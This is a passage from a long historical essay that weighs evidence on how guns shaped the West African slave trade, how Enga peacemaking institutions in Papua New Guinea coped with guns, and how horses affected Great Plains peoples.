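More guns did not always produce a larger state. The area around Bonny, a port in modern Nigeria, was among West Africa's largest gun importers, yet Inikori points out that Bonny was not the centre of a large empire. Most of its slaves came from the Aro, an inland trading people feared for their military strength and famous oracle, and many of the guns went to them. The historian David Northrup thought most people in the region used guns for hunting, self-defence and funerals. Later research by G. Ugo Nwokeji shows that the Aro pushed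 by force into the crowded Igbo country around the middle of the century, just as exports rose. Outside trade can explain why violence spread in both Asante and the Aro's region, but Asante became a kingdom while the Aro remained a network of traders, so local politics must explain much of the difference.

### The case for causes within Africa

John Thornton, David Eltis and Philip Curtin give more weight to conditions inside Africa. Thornton argues that slavery and slave trading were already widespread there, so Europeans bought from an existing market. In his view, African rulers wanted more guns because they were building larger armies for their own reasons, and the guns did not increase warfare. Curtin distinguishes political wars from economic ones. If rulers fought to gain territory or defeat rivals, the captives they sold were a by-product, and the number for sale would depend little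 on the price.

"I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief," the Asante king Osei Bonsu told the British envoy Joseph Dupuis, whose account appeared in 1824. But if he defeated an insolent king, he said, that king's gold, slaves and people were his by right. Britain had already outlawed the slave trade, which gave him a reason to deny raiding when speaking to a British official. His description may still be accurate, but even a war with political motives needed guns, and captives helped to pay for them.

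Eltis and Jennings raise a more technical objection. Although the number of guns rose tenfold, their share of the goods sent to Africa fell from 8.6 percent in the 1680s to 7.5 percent in the 1780s. If guns had driven the growth of the slave trade, one might expect their share to have risen. Guns were also good for defence, especially behind walls, so it is unclear whether they helped captors more than the people resisting them.

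### Whatley's test of the British trade

Whatley tried to settle the matter with annual figures for 1699 to 1807. He used the Transatlantic Slave Trade Database to count the captives taken aboard British ships, and British customs records to measure the goods sent to Africa. Customs officials valued the goods at fixed prices, mostly those of 1699, so a change in value reflects a change in quantity. He then subtracted the value of African goods that Britain imported, leaving the value of the goods traded for slaves.

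The customs records do not list guns separately, so he used gunpowder. Powder is arguably a better measure, because guns came in many types and lasted for years, while powder spoiled fast and every musket needed it.

Gunpowder and slave exports rose together over the century, but this proves little, since any two rising series look related. He therefore tested for a long-run equilibrium, a stable relationship to which the two series return after they have drifted apart. His preferred estimate of it is:

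ln(gunpowder) = 4.39 × ln(slaves) − 35.29

"ln" is the natural logarithm, so the equation means that a 1 percent rise in slave exports went with a rise of about 4.4 percent in gunpowder. He gave British powder more weight in years when British ships dominated their main ports, because captors sometimes used it to take people they then sold to the French or Portuguese.

The main test is whether slave exports rose after there was more gunpowder than this equation predicts. If the extra powder helped captors, exports should have risen with a delay, since raids and marches to the coast took time. For every 1 percent of excess gunpowder, slave exports rose by about 0.15 percent the next year. This result just misses the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance. Without the weighting, the estimate is 0.12 and could easily be due to chance.

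He also found that when slave exports rose, gunpowder shipments grew for the next two or three years. British ships took nearly 300 days on average to reach Africa and then America, so news of a good year for buying slaves rarely got back to Britain in time to change that year's cargoes. Together, the two effects form a cycle in which gunpowder imports and slave exports each increased the other.

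Whatley tested whether the effect was specific to weapons by replacing gunpowder in the equations with each of 17 other British goods, such as salt, linen, beads and tobacco. Most showed no similar effect. Wrought iron did, but the scholars who compiled the customs data think that category includes guns. Glass, miscellaneous manufactures and a group of textiles also had a significant positive effect in his main version of the test. His published article of 2018 is therefore too generous in describing the gunpowder result as surviving all 17 tests. One or two false positives among 17 goods would be normal at his significance threshold, so three goods that aren't weapons are a reason for some doubt. Perhaps part of the effect came from credit, if African traders received goods in one year and delivered captives in the next.

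His other check used spare capacity in the British gunpowder industry. The government bought far more powder in wartime than in peacetime, so when a war ended, manufacturers had idle mills and a product that was costly to store, and they could supply the African trade cheaply. Only about 12 percent of British powder went to Africa before abolition, according to *The British Gunpowder Industry and the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (2023), so a fall in military orders could free up a large amount relative to what Africa bought. Whatley measured spare capacity as the gap between the previous peak of government spending on weapons and current spending, a measure unrelated to African politics. When spare capacity led to more powder for Africa, slave exports rose the next year by 0.18 or 0.19 percent for each 1 percent increase in powder.

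This is his best evidence that powder caused captures, but it has two weaknesses. First, peace also freed ships and reopened markets, which could have raised slave exports without any extra powder. He partly accounts for this by controlling for the total cargo. Second, spare capacity predicts gunpowder shipments only moderately well. The usual measure of its strength, the F-statistic, is 7.2 in his better version, and economists generally want at least 10.

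### How large was the effect?

The 2017 working paper states that a 1 percent increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50 percent over five years. This cannot be right, because a 10 percent increase, which was not unusual in this trade, would then have multiplied slave exports at least sixfold. The abstract of the 2018 article mentions "large increases" and gives no number.

The mistake is probably in the units. The working paper's graph shows a response of about 0.5 after five years, meaning that 1 percent more gunpowder led to about half of 1 percent more captives. A simpler calculation in the same paper gives 0.36 to 0.40, which Whatley calls similar in size. On this reading, 10 percent more gunpowder led to 4 or 5 percent more captives. British ships carried away about 23,000 people a year around 1750, so the increase would have been roughly a thousand people a year.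 Doubling the gunpowder would have raised exports of captives by about a third. The effect was still large, because gunpowder shipments doubled several times during the century. Whatley has made his data and code public, so others can check the calculation.

His results also changed between drafts. In an earlier draft, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade*, Whatley (2014) found a cycle only in the first half of the century. Up to 1729, each additional 100 pounds of gunpowder was associated with about four more captives. After 1750, he argued, British traders dumped gunpowder on Africa when the military did not need it, and credit from British merchants paid for the expansion of slaving. In that draft he examined year-to-year changes within separate periods, while in the later paper he fitted one system of equations to the whole century.

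The two versions are hard to reconcile. In the later paper he suggests that the British data reflect cycles in the Bight of Biafra (the coast around Bonny), Sierra Leone and the Windward Coast, but exports from these regions took off only around 1740. If the cycle had faded by mid-century, it had little time to operate there. The evidence for some link between gunpowder and slave exports is therefore stronger than the evidence for when and where it operated.

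### Which objections the test answers

The study is strongest against Curtin's idea that captives were a by-product of political wars. There was no reason for such wars to follow the British government's spending on weapons, yet slave exports did. The study also partly answers Eltis and Jennings. Guns may have become a smaller share of the cargo, but the amount of powder per captive rose steeply, which matters more if powder was used to capture people. Still, some of the evidence fits Curtin and Thornton's view. A rise in slave exports brought in more gunpowder afterwards, as one would expect if rulers sold prisoners to arm themselves for their own wars.

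Whatley's evidence is less useful for individual kingdoms, because British traders did not dominate the Gold Coast and were never major buyers in the Bight of Benin, where the kingdom of Dahomey built a large standing army with imported guns. The case for a gun-slave cycle behind Asante and Dahomey therefore rests on Dutch letters and historians' accounts, which most specialists find convincing. *Jihad over Centuries* (2022) uses Inikori's records of 111 voyages and finds that areas far from West Africa's old inland centres had better access to guns. Distance from those centres also predicts slave exports.

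The test also does not show how common slavery was before the Atlantic trade. The historian J. D. Fage argued in 1959 that coastal societies already had slaves, and that merchants began by selling them. Rodney replied in 1966 that, on the coast between the Gambia River and Cape Mount, exports grew because foreign demand led to new enslavement. Fage later moved closer to Rodney, accepting that the Atlantic trade had expanded African slavery. Whatley (2022), in *How the International Slave Trades Underdeveloped Africa*, supports Rodney with evidence that societies more exposed to capture were more likely to practise slavery around 1900, especially those without a central government.

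Wars among European powers disrupted Atlantic shipping in the 1740s, 1770s and 1790s, and exports of enslaved people fell sharply. If the trade caused the wars in the West African interior, fighting there should have eased in those decades too. Shipping records cannot show whether it did, because captors might have gone on raiding and kept their captives to work or fight for them.

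## The case for peacemaking institutions: the Enga of Papua New Guinea

Wiessner and Pupu study how people could stop a war once it had begun, whereas the debates about New Zealand and West Africa are mostly about who had guns, who sold them and what the sellers wanted in return. Their work on the Enga is the best support for the view that a society's means of making peace decide how it absorbs a new weapon. On this view, wars drag on where nobody can end a quarrel on terms that both sides accept, and a society that can build or adapt a way of doing so will recover even if the weapons remain.

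The Enga are a good test because for most of their history no ruler could impose peace on them. They lived in clans of roughly 100 to 1,000 people, grouped into tribes. Their leaders, called "big-men", could persuade and reward people but not command them. The Enga also had to find a way out of severe wars twice, after a new crop arrived and again after guns did.

### How a new crop led to wars and then to payments for peace

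Enga peacemaking grew out of the wars that followed the arrival of the sweet potato. Wiessner and colleagues reconstructed this history from the oral traditions of 110 tribes, which they dated by genealogy, so the dates before European contact are approximate. Versions from different clans rarely disagreed on major points.

The sweet potato arrived around the mid-1600s, and in the west of the region it rescued people from famine. It grew on poorer soil and at higher altitudes than taro, an older staple, and pigs would eat it raw, so families could raise many more pigs. People moved down from the high country into the valleys to plant it. Land was plentiful at first, and relatives by marriage often welcomed the newcomers as extra labour, but the valleys later filled. None of the 31 earlier wars described in Enga oral traditions began over land, but in the nineteenth century land disputes and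 killings became the most common triggers. The worst fighting came between about 1795 and 1855. In one series of wars, in the Ambum valley, 21 clans lost their homes and 160 square kilometres of land changed hands.

The Enga already paid compensation to allies who lost men in their wars, but they paid little to enemies, reasoning that an enemy had come to kill them. That changed from about 1850, when a defeated clan could no longer easily move to empty land. Neighbouring clans also supplied each other with wives and trading partners, so a permanent feud did both sides great harm. The Timali clan credits its first payment to an enemy to a man named Wambi. After men from a brother clan murdered Wambi's brother Loene and a war followed, Wambi arranged compensation for the enemy's dead.

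A settlement of this kind took two years or more. Women who had married in from the enemy clan were often the first to find out, when they visited their relatives, whether that clan was willing to settle. The victim's family then sent small gifts in private to the killer's clan, which had to pay compensation if it accepted them. The killer's clan gave a public feast of steamed pork. The victim's clan sent more private gifts, and the killer's clan eventually repaid them with live pigs, giving at least one more than it owed.

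The slow pace of compensation eased the commitment problem, because the victim's clan had a reason to hold back from revenge until the last pigs arrived, and by then tempers had cooled. Individual families gave and received the pigs, so many people on each side had a personal stake in the peace. Big-men looked for anyone who felt cheated and might take revenge, and gave him a pig from their own herds. Because every death now required compensation, clans also adopted rules to keep wars small. Fighters were not to kill women or children, burn women's houses or finish off the wounded.

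Payments to enemies created a large demand for pigs, which the Tee exchange cycle helped to meet. Partners in one clan after another passed pigs and other valuables along set routes, so a family could draw on wealth from far beyond its own relatives. The cycle grew from a few clans on the old trade routes to some 40,000 people in 355 clans by the time Europeans arrived. A war on the route could hold up the pigs, which probably gave distant clans an interest in ending it. The Great Ceremonial Wars of central Enga were huge staged contests that ended in exchanges of pigs. Tribes gave them up one by one until about 1940, largely because the Tee brought similar wealth at less cost.

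*Youths, elders, and the wages of war in Enga province* (Wiessner 2010) describes the result as a hundred years of successful efforts to keep war in check and promote prosperity. The claim about war is generous. Wiessner and colleagues use an estimate that war killed 15 to 25 percent of men before colonial rule. Spread over fifty years of life, that would be 150 to 250 deaths a year per 100,000 people, or three to five times the rate after guns arrived. The calculation is rough, but it supports the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that societies without a state were usually very violent. Wiessner replies, in the University of Utah summary, that small societies varied widely and that some controlled violence well. The payments could end a particular war and let trade grow without making war rare.

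The method also worked less well between groups with fewer ties. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt found that in wars between about 1900 and 1955, clans left 11 percent of enemy deaths uncompensated when the enemy was a "brother" clan and 44 percent when it came from another tribe, though Wiessner and colleagues think 44 percent is too high. Peace settlements did not cover land, so a later generation could fight over the same valley again.

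### Guns and the loss of the elders' control

Australian officials suppressed war in the 1950s and 1960s, and missions ended many of the old rituals. These included the bachelors' cults, in which elders secluded young men in the forest, taught them discipline and decided when they could marry. War returned a few years before independence in 1975, but people still fought with bows and arrows. Wiessner, who used to take her lunch up a hill to watch, recalls that it was "almost like a football game". The last great Tee took place in 1978 and 1979.

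The clans' refusal to use guns was in effect an informal arms control agreement, and it depended on the young men of every clan obeying it. In 1990 some youths broke it, to the dismay of most people, and an arms race began.

Guns also changed who could start a war. In the past, all the men of a clan met to weigh the risks before they fought. Now a few young men with rifles, aged about 17 to 28, could start a war without the clan's consent. They replaced pitched battles with ambushes and raids, which neither the elders nor the courts could control. One elder told Wiessner that when he tried to settle a conflict in the old way, young men with high-powered weapons ordered him to leave because his day was over.

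Clans also began to hire gunmen, called "Rambos" or "hiremen", who were skilled with semi-automatic weapons. The old pressures to settle would have had little effect on these men, because a hired fighter might have no relatives on the other side and did not have to raise the pigs given as compensation for the people he killed. Fighters burned missions and high schools, whole valleys emptied, and thousands of people became refugees.

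### How the village courts regained authority

The courts that helped to end the fighting existed before the guns arrived. A 1974 law set up village courts, separate from the formal district courts, in which elected local leaders with little official training settled disputes by custom. A branch for tribal wars, Operation Mekim Save, followed in 1982. During the 1990s neither could do much against armed youths.

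The elders regained their authority when people wanted the fighting to stop, after war had driven families off their land and ruined the economy. Wiessner and Pupu interviewed more than 300 people about how violence fell. An article in *Science*, as summarised by IIRP, an institute that promotes restorative justice, lists weariness with war first among the reasons they gave.

Magistrates first arranged a ceasefire. They sent a quarter of the fighters home to "drink Coca Cola" and make peace, where earlier generations would have chewed sugar cane. A partial withdrawal is easier to accept than a full one because neither side is defenceless if the other cheats. The magistrates then held outdoor hearings and decided how much compensation, usually in pigs, each community owed for deaths and other offences. Christian festivities helped people accept the result, much as older rituals had done. The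 Enga also created "worry courts", in which one or two leaders mediated a dispute on the spot before it could grow.

The district courts were a poor alternative to the intertribal court. Only 10 percent of their cases ended in a fine or jail. Judges dismissed many of the others because witnesses did not appear, and in the rest the parties withdrew and went to the intertribal court, where 98 percent of cases ended in a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. These figures overstate the gap somewhat, since compensation may go unpaid and negotiations may fail.

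### What the numbers show

Wiessner and Pupu collected data on precolonial wars, 501 wars fought between 1991 and 2010, and 129 customary court sessions. They defined a war as any organised armed conflict between political communities that ended in a peace agreement. Average deaths per war rose about fivefold after guns arrived, then fell almost to their old level.

| Period | Average deaths per war |
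|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The share of wars that killed 51 to 300 people fell from 9 percent in 1991–95 to 1 percent in 2006–10, while the share that killed one to five rose from 23 to 74 percent.

The number of wars, however, kept rising until about 2009. If the wars had been spread evenly across the four periods, these averages would imply about 6,400 deaths. Wiessner and Pupu counted 4,816, so more of the wars must have come in the later, less deadly years. Their abstract describes a radical decline in the frequency of war as well, but that can apply only to 2010 and 2011, when few wars took place. They also report that total deaths fell steadily from 2005. This can't be inferred from the averages alone, because a nearly fourfold rise in the number of wars would have cancelled the fall in deaths per war.

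The rise in the number of wars is some of the best evidence that the courts mattered. If exhaustion alone had ended the violence, people would probably have started fewer wars. Instead they started more and stopped them sooner, as one would expect if quarrels were as common as ever and mediators had become better at ending them. Clans may also have stopped early because their rivals were now equally well armed. Other regions with automatic rifles offer some evidence on this possibility.

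Exhaustion must still explain much of the timing. The war courts had existed since 1982, yet deaths per war hardly fell during the 1990s. Wiessner herself dates the courts' success from when people were exhausted. The Enga case is therefore better evidence of how wars end than of when they end.

Wiessner and Pupu studied only the Enga, so there is also no comparison group. Without figures from neighbours who had similar guns but weaker courts, it is hard to tell how far deaths would have fallen anyway. The provincial government helped to fund the work.

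### The return of war

The peace did not last. Joe Barak of Papua New Guinea's National Research Institute counted 79 violent incidents in Enga between 2018 and 2022, more than in any other Highlands province (RNZ, *Leaders of PNG province plagued by violence vow to weed out illegal guns*, 2026). The 2022 national election made the violence worse. Supporters of rival candidates have fought deadly battles in at least two Enga electorates at each of the past few elections, and the Kompiam-Ambum electorate has suffered repeated tribal violence since the 2022 vote.

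The deadliest known incident came in February 2024. Los Angeles Times' *Tribal violence in Papua New Guinea kills dozens of combatants and bystanders* (2024) reports that a tribe, its allies and mercenaries ran into an ambush on their way to attack a neighbouring tribe. Police first counted 53 dead but then revised the number, and later reports give at least 49. Kabuni's *Enga tribal violence* (2024) also reports 60 deaths in 2023 and up to 30 in September 2024 near the Porgera gold mine, in fighting that involved 17 tribes.

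By these counts, the new wars kill fewer people than the old ones, which killed about 240 Enga a year on average between 1991 and 2010. But the counts may be far too low. Smith Thomas, a former commander of tribal fighters, told Faa and Gunga (2026, *Women trafficked, kids taught to shoot in PNG's tribal warfare industry*) that he and his allies had lost around 800 people in seven years, which would be more than 110 a year for a single alliance. Thomas may be exaggerating or guessing, and press reports may miss many deaths in remote valleys. It is unclear whether war now kills fewer Enga than in the 1990s.

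The conduct of war has clearly worsened, and in at least some wars the rules that once protected women and children no longer hold. In ReliefWeb's *Enga Province, Papua New Guinea* (2026), the aid groups CARE and SARI Global conclude that warfare once governed by ritual and traditional authority has become professionalised violence that systematically targets civilians. In August 2025, according to ReliefWeb's *Papua New Guinea* (2025), attackers struck a funeral gathering in the Maip-Mulitaka area, injured at least 12 people and burned up to four villages. Thomas said that children as young as seven or eight go into battle. The researcher Barbara Komainde found that clans give women and girls to mercenaries as payment, and a mercenary confirmed it.

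In 2026 the government turned to force. In January an elite police unit raided suspected gun owners in Wapenamanda and killed five people. Critics alleged that some were innocent, but the prime minister, James Marape, defended the use of lethal force. In an April statement, *Joint Security Operations in Enga Continues Targeting Illegal Firearms & Violent Offenders* (Royal Papua New Guinea Constabulary, 2026), the provincial police commander describes an ambush on soldiers who had just seized a homemade gun. Soldiers also shot dead two men who had fired on them at Porgera.

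Killings continued. Jimal (2026), in *Enga PPC Says the Law Will Take Its Course Following Killings*, reports that after deaths in Laiagam in June, two communities were urged to stay calm and leave the matter to the law. According to Dumavi, the governor, Sir Peter Ipatas, backed the national gun amnesty but complained that nobody had formally briefed the provinces. He also asked people to cooperate with village court magistrates.

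### Why the peace did not last

Wealthy and powerful people may have done most to restart the wars. Komainde and Jerry Singirok, a former commander of the country's defence force, surveyed about 1,200 people across the Highlands about illegal guns. Of these, 48 percent said the guns came across borders, 24 percent named elites, politicians and businessmen, and 16 percent named police, soldiers and prison officers. The survey measures what people believe, and the answers overlap because a politician can buy a smuggled gun. Village women told Komainde that ordinary people could not afford high-powered guns. According to the survey's draft report, elites, often far from the fighting, buy them for remote tribes to protect land, mining interests and seats in parliament.

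This matters for Wiessner and Pupu's view because elites used to be the peacemakers. According to Devpolicy Blog, they mediated, organised compensation and drew on their reputations to rebuild trust. Some now live in distant cities, so they do not lose their own gardens in a war. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, treats hired gunmen as a symptom of the patronage networks that pay them. It also describes a loop in which communities arm themselves because the state cannot protect them, and their weapons weaken the state further.

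Mining money explains part of the violence. Porgera's mine has operated since the 1990s and has drawn in many settlers. Landowners dispute the royalties, and a local member of parliament, Tom Lino, said the mine had reopened too hastily, without proper negotiation or resettlement. But mining cannot explain all of the violence, because Wapenamanda, at the other end of the province, has also seen some of the worst fighting.

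Mercenaries make wars deadlier and perhaps longer, since they earn their living from fighting. One of them, Jacob Luke, owns three M-16s that he says he took from people he killed. But mercenaries were already common in the 1990s, and deaths fell anyway. Devpolicy Blog reports that only a handful of people in each community use the guns, and Wiessner has found many mercenaries willing to stop if they had another way to make a living.

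Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that the peace might fail. They thought a growing population of discontented youths and political conflict over natural resources could bring "a new round of warfare". They also feared that as Enga society grew, people would be less willing to pay compensation for kinsmen they barely knew. Porgera bears out the warning about resources. In 2026 Ipatas complained that young people were causing fights without the tribe's agreement, much as elders had in the 1990s. The prediction about larger groups is harder to check, since nobody seems to have measured whether people now refuse to pay. Meggitt's figures make it plausible, because even in the early twentieth century clans compensated strangers less often than relatives. Wiessner and Pupu said little about elections in their warning, although they knew that politicians were supplying rifles.

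The relapse counts against the strongest version of their view, in which good peacemaking is enough even if the weapons remain. The courts ended wars but left the guns in the villages, so any new quarrel could become deadly at once. The evidence better fits a narrower version, in which compensation works between people who must go on living, marrying and trading with one another. A candidate in the capital, a hired gunman or a settler at the mine depends much less on those ties.

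*Slow peacebuilding* tries to extend the old system to such people. It suggests that leaders promise in court not to fund violence and lose money if they break the promise. It also proposes paid local monitors to deal with small breaches before they spread, jobs outside the province for gunmen, and a gun buy-back at the end of each war. Buy-backs have failed in Enga before, though similar schemes succeeded in Solomon Islands and Bougainville. The proposal depends on better security, because people will not sell their guns while they need them for protection.

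Low state capacity is an equally basic problem for the government's use of force. Kabuni reports one police officer for every 1,845 people, against a recommended one for every 450, and tribes in Enga are often better armed than the police. The next national election, due in 2027, will test whether the crackdown has changed anything.

Neither approach deals directly with pressure on land. *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?* (O'Regan, 2026) reports that a landslide in Enga buried more than 2,000 people in May 2024 after weeks of heavy rain. The survivors moved onto nearby land, and the fighting that followed kept aid workers out. O'Regan's research traces this sequence from extreme rain to displacement to conflict over land. The Enga had also faced crowded valleys in the nineteenth century, but the payments they devised then compensated for deaths without settling who owned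 the land.

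## The case for economic and environmental strain: horses on the Great Plains

In the nineteenth century the Enga fought over valleys that a new crop had helped to fill with people. Horses set off a similar competition for land on the Great Plains. They best support the view that a useful technology can undermine a society through its effects on food, land, wealth and rank as well as through war. Hämäläinen, the historian who has argued this most fully, accepts that horses helped Native peoples move, hunt, trade and fight better, but argues that the gains and the damage had the same source. Unlike muskets, horses have to eat every day, so people who own thousands of them need land for grazing even in peacetime.

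He quotes a Cheyenne tradition in which the creator, Maheo, lets the people have horses but warns them, "If you have horses everything will be changed for you forever." They will have to keep moving to find pasture, Maheo says, and fight other tribes that want it.

The Plains stretch from Texas into Canada, so horses did much better in some places than in others. According to Hämäläinen, southern peoples ended up with too many horses and northern peoples with too few, and only the Lakotas and their closest allies kept a number that worked. No tribe could change the climate, which makes the comparison a rough natural experiment, though the tribes also differed in their trade and their exposure to disease. A family needed about six horses to live as mounted nomads: one for hunting, two for riding and three to carry the tent and other belongings. Hämäläinen's figures for what families actually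 had come from travellers' estimates:

| People | Horses per family |
|---|---|
| Comanches and Kiowas, early 1800s | about 35, including mules |
| Southern Plains tribes, 1850s and 1860s | up to 80 |
| Crows | 15 to 22 |
| Lakotas | about 20 |
| Piegans (the southernmost Blackfeet) | about 10 |
| Most other northern tribes | 1 to 5 |
| Mandans, Hidatsas and Arikaras | 1 or 2 |

### Why Comanche herds needed Apache land

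The Apaches and the Comanches both had horses when they fought over the southern Plains. The Apaches were skilled riders by the 1650s and combined mounted bison hunting with farming in the river valleys. The Comanches, who came down from the Rocky Mountains with their Ute allies in the early eighteenth century, built their whole way of life around horses.

The Comanches and Apaches fought over the river valleys. Hämäläinen (2021), in *The Kinetic Empires of Native American Nomads*, explains that a large herd needed rich grass, shelter and water low in salt, and that only the river bottoms offered all three. Few such places existed, and Apache gardens already occupied many of them. Horses eat and trample crops, so a herd and a garden could not easily share the same ground. The Comanches needed more of the valleys as their herds grew, and their horses helped them take the land. Apache farmers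 had to stay near their fields, where mounted raiders could attack without warning.

Hämäläinen calls this war inevitable, but that may be too strong, because the Comanches later let other peoples hunt on their land in return for trading rights.

By the early 1760s the Comanches held about a quarter of a million square miles, but they had little access to guns and iron, and enemies surrounded them. They solved the problem by raiding Spanish settlements in New Mexico and Texas for horses and trading them to northern peoples, who lost many of their own each winter, and to eastern peoples, who lived too far from Spanish ranches to get their own. In return they received guns, iron tools, cloth and corn. At a single fair in 1847 they reportedly sold 1,500 mules to the Osages for goods worth $75,000.

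This trade brought peace to much of the region, because neighbours who wanted horses had good reason to stay friendly with the sellers. The Kiowas made peace with the Comanches in 1806, and in 1840 both tribes agreed to share the Arkansas River basin with the Cheyennes and the Arapahoes. Hämäläinen describes the Comanche country of the late eighteenth century as one of the safest places in early America. But the trade depended on taking horses from people outside it. Comanches and Kiowas raided deep into Texas and northern Mexico and brought back hundreds of captives, whom they put to work herding. An observer wrote in 1846 that people on Mexico's northern frontier had barricaded their ranches and were afraid to go outdoors.

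### Too many horses in the south

The southern tribes depended on horses for trade and bison for food, and both animals needed the same river bottoms to survive the winter. Comanche families owned five or six times as many horses and mules as hunting and travel required, and kept the extra animals for trade and prestige. Horses may also have passed diseases such as anthrax to the bison.

Wealth in horses also changed relations within the tribe. A few men with dozens or hundreds of spare horses dominated the trade, gave away goods to win followers, and acquired several wives and captives to do the heavy work. Most families had ten to twenty horses. Men with few or none had to borrow horses for hunting and tend the owners' herds in return, and many could not marry.

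Bison were scarce on the Texas Plains by the 1830s. By the 1850s they were disappearing everywhere on the western Plains south of the Platte River, and the tribes suffered periodic famines. Hämäläinen argues that the Comanches could no longer recover their numbers after epidemics because they were short of food. Their population fell from about 20,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 5,000 in the 1860s. They dismantled their trade network and gave up large areas to Texan ranchers.

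The main new grazers were probably wild horses rather than the Comanches' own herds. *Horse*, an encyclopedia entry by Hämäläinen, reports about two million wild horses between the Rio Grande and the Arkansas River, descended from strays that raiders had left behind. If 20,000 Comanches lived in households of about ten, and each household had 35 horses, they owned about 70,000, or one for every 29 wild ones. Herds that people kept in the valleys all winter may have done more damage per animal. But even if the Comanches had limited their own herds, they could not have controlled the total number of horses.

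### Too few horses in the north

North of the Platte, long winters killed horses or left them too weak to work. In the winter of 1801–02 the Gros Ventres, a people of the far northern Plains, lost between 80 and 100 horses to the cold and more than 100 to raiders, which left them with almost none. Most northern families never reached the minimum of six horses. They walked when the camp moved, loaded their belongings on dogs, and hunted on foot by driving bison into large corrals, which took many people and often failed.

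Scarcity made inequality worse. A man with several horses could hunt bison and bring in many more hides than his neighbours. Women did the laborious work of preparing the hides as robes for American traders. Men often paid for marriages in horses, so those with more horses could have more wives and sell more robes. Wealthy Blackfeet also lent horses to poor hunters and took between half and all of the robes as payment. Rich men in the south often gave horses away, which let some wealth circulate, but those in the north mostly lent them, and rank there became hereditary.

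Shortage also led to constant raiding. The Assiniboines and Crees did little to protect their horses in winter and traded guns to the Blackfeet to replace those they lost. Between 1795 and 1802 fur companies built posts that sold guns to the Blackfeet directly. The Blackfeet stopped supplying horses, and the Assiniboines and Crees began to steal them. They also sold guns to mountain peoples, who pushed into Blackfoot territory, while the Blackfeet raided the Crows to replace their own losses.

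The raids went on for more than half a century. Raiders came for horses but also killed people, whose relatives then sought revenge. Travellers estimated that women made up 65 to 75 percent of many northern societies. The capture of women from other tribes may explain part of the imbalance, but heavy losses among men are the most likely main cause.

War also depleted the bison herds. Tribes hunted more to pay for weapons, and they fought over the borderlands that might otherwise have given the animals a refuge. In the 1840s the herds were declining on both sides of the upper Missouri, and many people starved. By 1877 the United States and Canada had confined all these tribes to reservations after only a few fights.

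### Why the Lakotas lasted longer

In the mid-eighteenth century the Lakotas had few horses and could not get past the mounted farming peoples on the Missouri River. In the 1780s they bought and stole enough horses from the Arikaras, one of these peoples, to fight on horseback. Between 1780 and 1795 smallpox killed a far larger share of the farming peoples than of the more mobile Lakotas. By 1850 the Lakotas controlled the country between the Platte and the upper Missouri.

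Hämäläinen attributes the Lakotas' staying power to winters cold enough to keep their herds small but mild enough for mounted hunting. With about twenty horses per family, they left room for bison in the river valleys. Their bison did not noticeably decline until the mid-1840s, and hunting was still good in the 1860s. In the 1820s the Lakotas and the Comanches had each numbered more than 20,000. By the early 1870s there were fewer than 4,000 Comanches, while more than 11,000 Lakotas still lived outside the government agencies. The Lakotas and their Cheyenne and Arapaho allies defeated the United States in 1868 and 1876.

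The Crows' history casts doubt on herd size as the whole explanation. They had about as many horses per family as the Lakotas and wintered them in sheltered mountain canyons, yet raids by the Blackfeet, the Gros Ventres and finally the Lakotas nearly destroyed the Crows. The Lakotas had more people and stronger allies. Moderate herds can help explain why bison survived longer on the northern Plains, but not why the Lakotas ended up hunting bison on land that had belonged to the Crows.

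### Disease, American expansion and the robe trade

Other causes may have done more harm than horses. The Mandans, who farmed beside the Missouri, sold most of the horses that passed through their villages and kept only one or two per household, so the animals did not ruin their fields, and their harvests stayed large. But traders brought infections into the crowded villages, and fear of Lakota attacks kept people from scattering. The smallpox epidemic of 1837–38 killed nearly all the Mandans, along with half of the Arikaras and a third of the Hidatsas. Horses contributed indirectly, since they carried both the trade and the Lakotas, but smallpox would probably have devastated crowded villages on a major river even without them.

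Among the Comanches, too, disease seems to have reduced the population before hunger did. In his 2021 chapter, Hämäläinen suggests that the population of the Comanche country may have neared 40,000 by the late eighteenth century. If that is right and there were about 20,000 Comanches in the 1820s, the population had halved before bison became scarce in Texas. Both estimates are rough, and they may not count the same people, since the larger one could include captives. They are still a reason to think that epidemics began the decline and hunger mainly slowed the recovery.

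The robe trade is a weaker alternative explanation. Cheyennes and Arapahoes began producing robes heavily in the 1820s, which reduced the southern herds. But the Lakotas, who sold tens of thousands of robes a year from the early 1830s, were more involved in the trade than the southern nomads, and their bison lasted longer, so the trade alone cannot explain the difference. Horses alone cannot explain it either, because the Lakotas also lived away from the overland trails and from the eastern peoples whom the United States had forced west. Drought made the shortage worse in the south.

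American expansion ended the independence of the Plains peoples, but the bison south of the Platte were already declining in the 1850s, and hunger had weakened the southern tribes by the time the army arrived. Professional hunters had killed the last bison on the central Plains by 1868. In Comanche and Kiowa country, hunters whom the army protected and supplied had nearly wiped out the herds by the autumn of 1874. Soldiers slaughtered captured horses and attacked in winter, when the tribes were least able to move.

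The Comanches' response to the shortage counts against Hämäläinen's claim that the contradictions of horse use were "unsolvable". They had begun to raise more horses for food, as herding peoples elsewhere do with their livestock. This was a desperate measure, but it might have worked, and the army attacked before they had completed the change. The evidence supports a more limited version of his argument. Horses explain much of the fighting among tribes and the growth of inequality, and they contributed to the loss of bison. But disease probably killed more people, and the United States took the land.

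### Horses before the written record

Hämäläinen (2003) dates the main spread of horses from the Pueblo Revolt of 1680, when Pueblo people drove the Spanish out of New Mexico and took their herds. He has horses reaching the Rocky Mountain Shoshones by 1700 and the farthest corners of the northern Plains by the 1750s. *Early dispersal of domestic horses into the Great Plains and northern Rockies* (Taylor, Librado and colleagues, 2023), which Shield Chief Gover co-wrote, found that horses had reached the northern Rockies and the central Plains earlier, by the first half of the seventeenth century, probably through Native trade networks. The team dated horse bones from museum collections and studied the animals' DNA, diet and signs of riding or veterinary care.

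*Scientists Uplift Indigenous Human-Horse Histories*, a SAPIENS article by two of the researchers, describes individual horses. A foal was born and died around 1650 at Blacks Fork, Wyoming, in the country of the Comanches' ancestors, though a European wrote in 1724 that the Comanches had not yet managed to raise any colts. Another horse from the mid-seventeenth century, on the Missouri River, probably ate maize in winter, which suggests that people fed it. The Comanche historian Jimmy Arterberry says the finds agree with his people's oral tradition that they raised horses before they moved south.

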